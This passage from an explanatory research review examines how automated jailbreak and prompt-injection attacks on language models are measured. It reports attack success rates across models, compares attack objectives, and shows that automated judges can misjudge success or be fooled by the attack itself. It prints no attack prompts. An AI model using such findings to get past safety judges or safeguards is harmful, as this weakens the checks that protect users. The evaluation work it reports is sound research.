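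*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compares single and summed objectives more directly. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task. On Qwen3-4B, the model the attacks were built on, attacks made for one task succeeded 61.3% of the time, and attacks made by summing the objectives for many tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time. On the larger Qwen3-32B, the many-task attacks did better, succeeding 36.0% of the time compared with 24.7% for the single-task attacks. Neither kind reached 2% on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

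Pooling results across suffixes can also shrink the differences between objectives. On OpenAI's o3-mini, Huang and colleagues' best single suffix succeeded on 66% of requests, while the best suffix from a rival attack, SCAV, succeeded on 40%. When each attack could try all 50 of its suffixes, the success rates were 78% for Huang and colleagues' attack and 80% for SCAV.

### The judge changes the score

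Whether a jailbreak counts as a success depends on the judge, whereas an image classifier's error can be checked against a known label. Some early studies counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Zhu and colleagues compared three later judges with their own hand labels and found that the judges overestimated success rates by up to 30 percentage points. On Gemma 2, the estimate was nearly 40% when the true rate was about 10%. The mistakes were all on incomplete and unfaithful replies, which the standard loss tends to produce, so a lenient judge can hide this fault in the loss.

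Judges can also be too strict. Huang and colleagues found that their judge missed some harmful replies, such as those in foreign languages. When they scored the same attacks on GPT-4o with two judges, the first put the success rate at 44% and the second at 56%. On GPT-4, the second judge was stricter, with a rate of 26% against the first's 32%.

An attack that maximises a judge's score may do so partly by fooling the judge. In Geisler and colleagues' PGD experiments, one judge guided the attack and another scored it. For replies of the same length, the new objective's success rates were on average 13 points higher under the guiding judge than under the other, compared with 3 points for attacks that targeted the fixed opening. The new objective still beat the old one on all five models when the second judge scored longer replies. But in their GCG experiments, including those on circuit breakers,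 the same judge guided the attack and scored the result. One reply it counted as a success, to a request about downloading pirated files without getting caught, contains advice to avoid copyrighted or illegal content.
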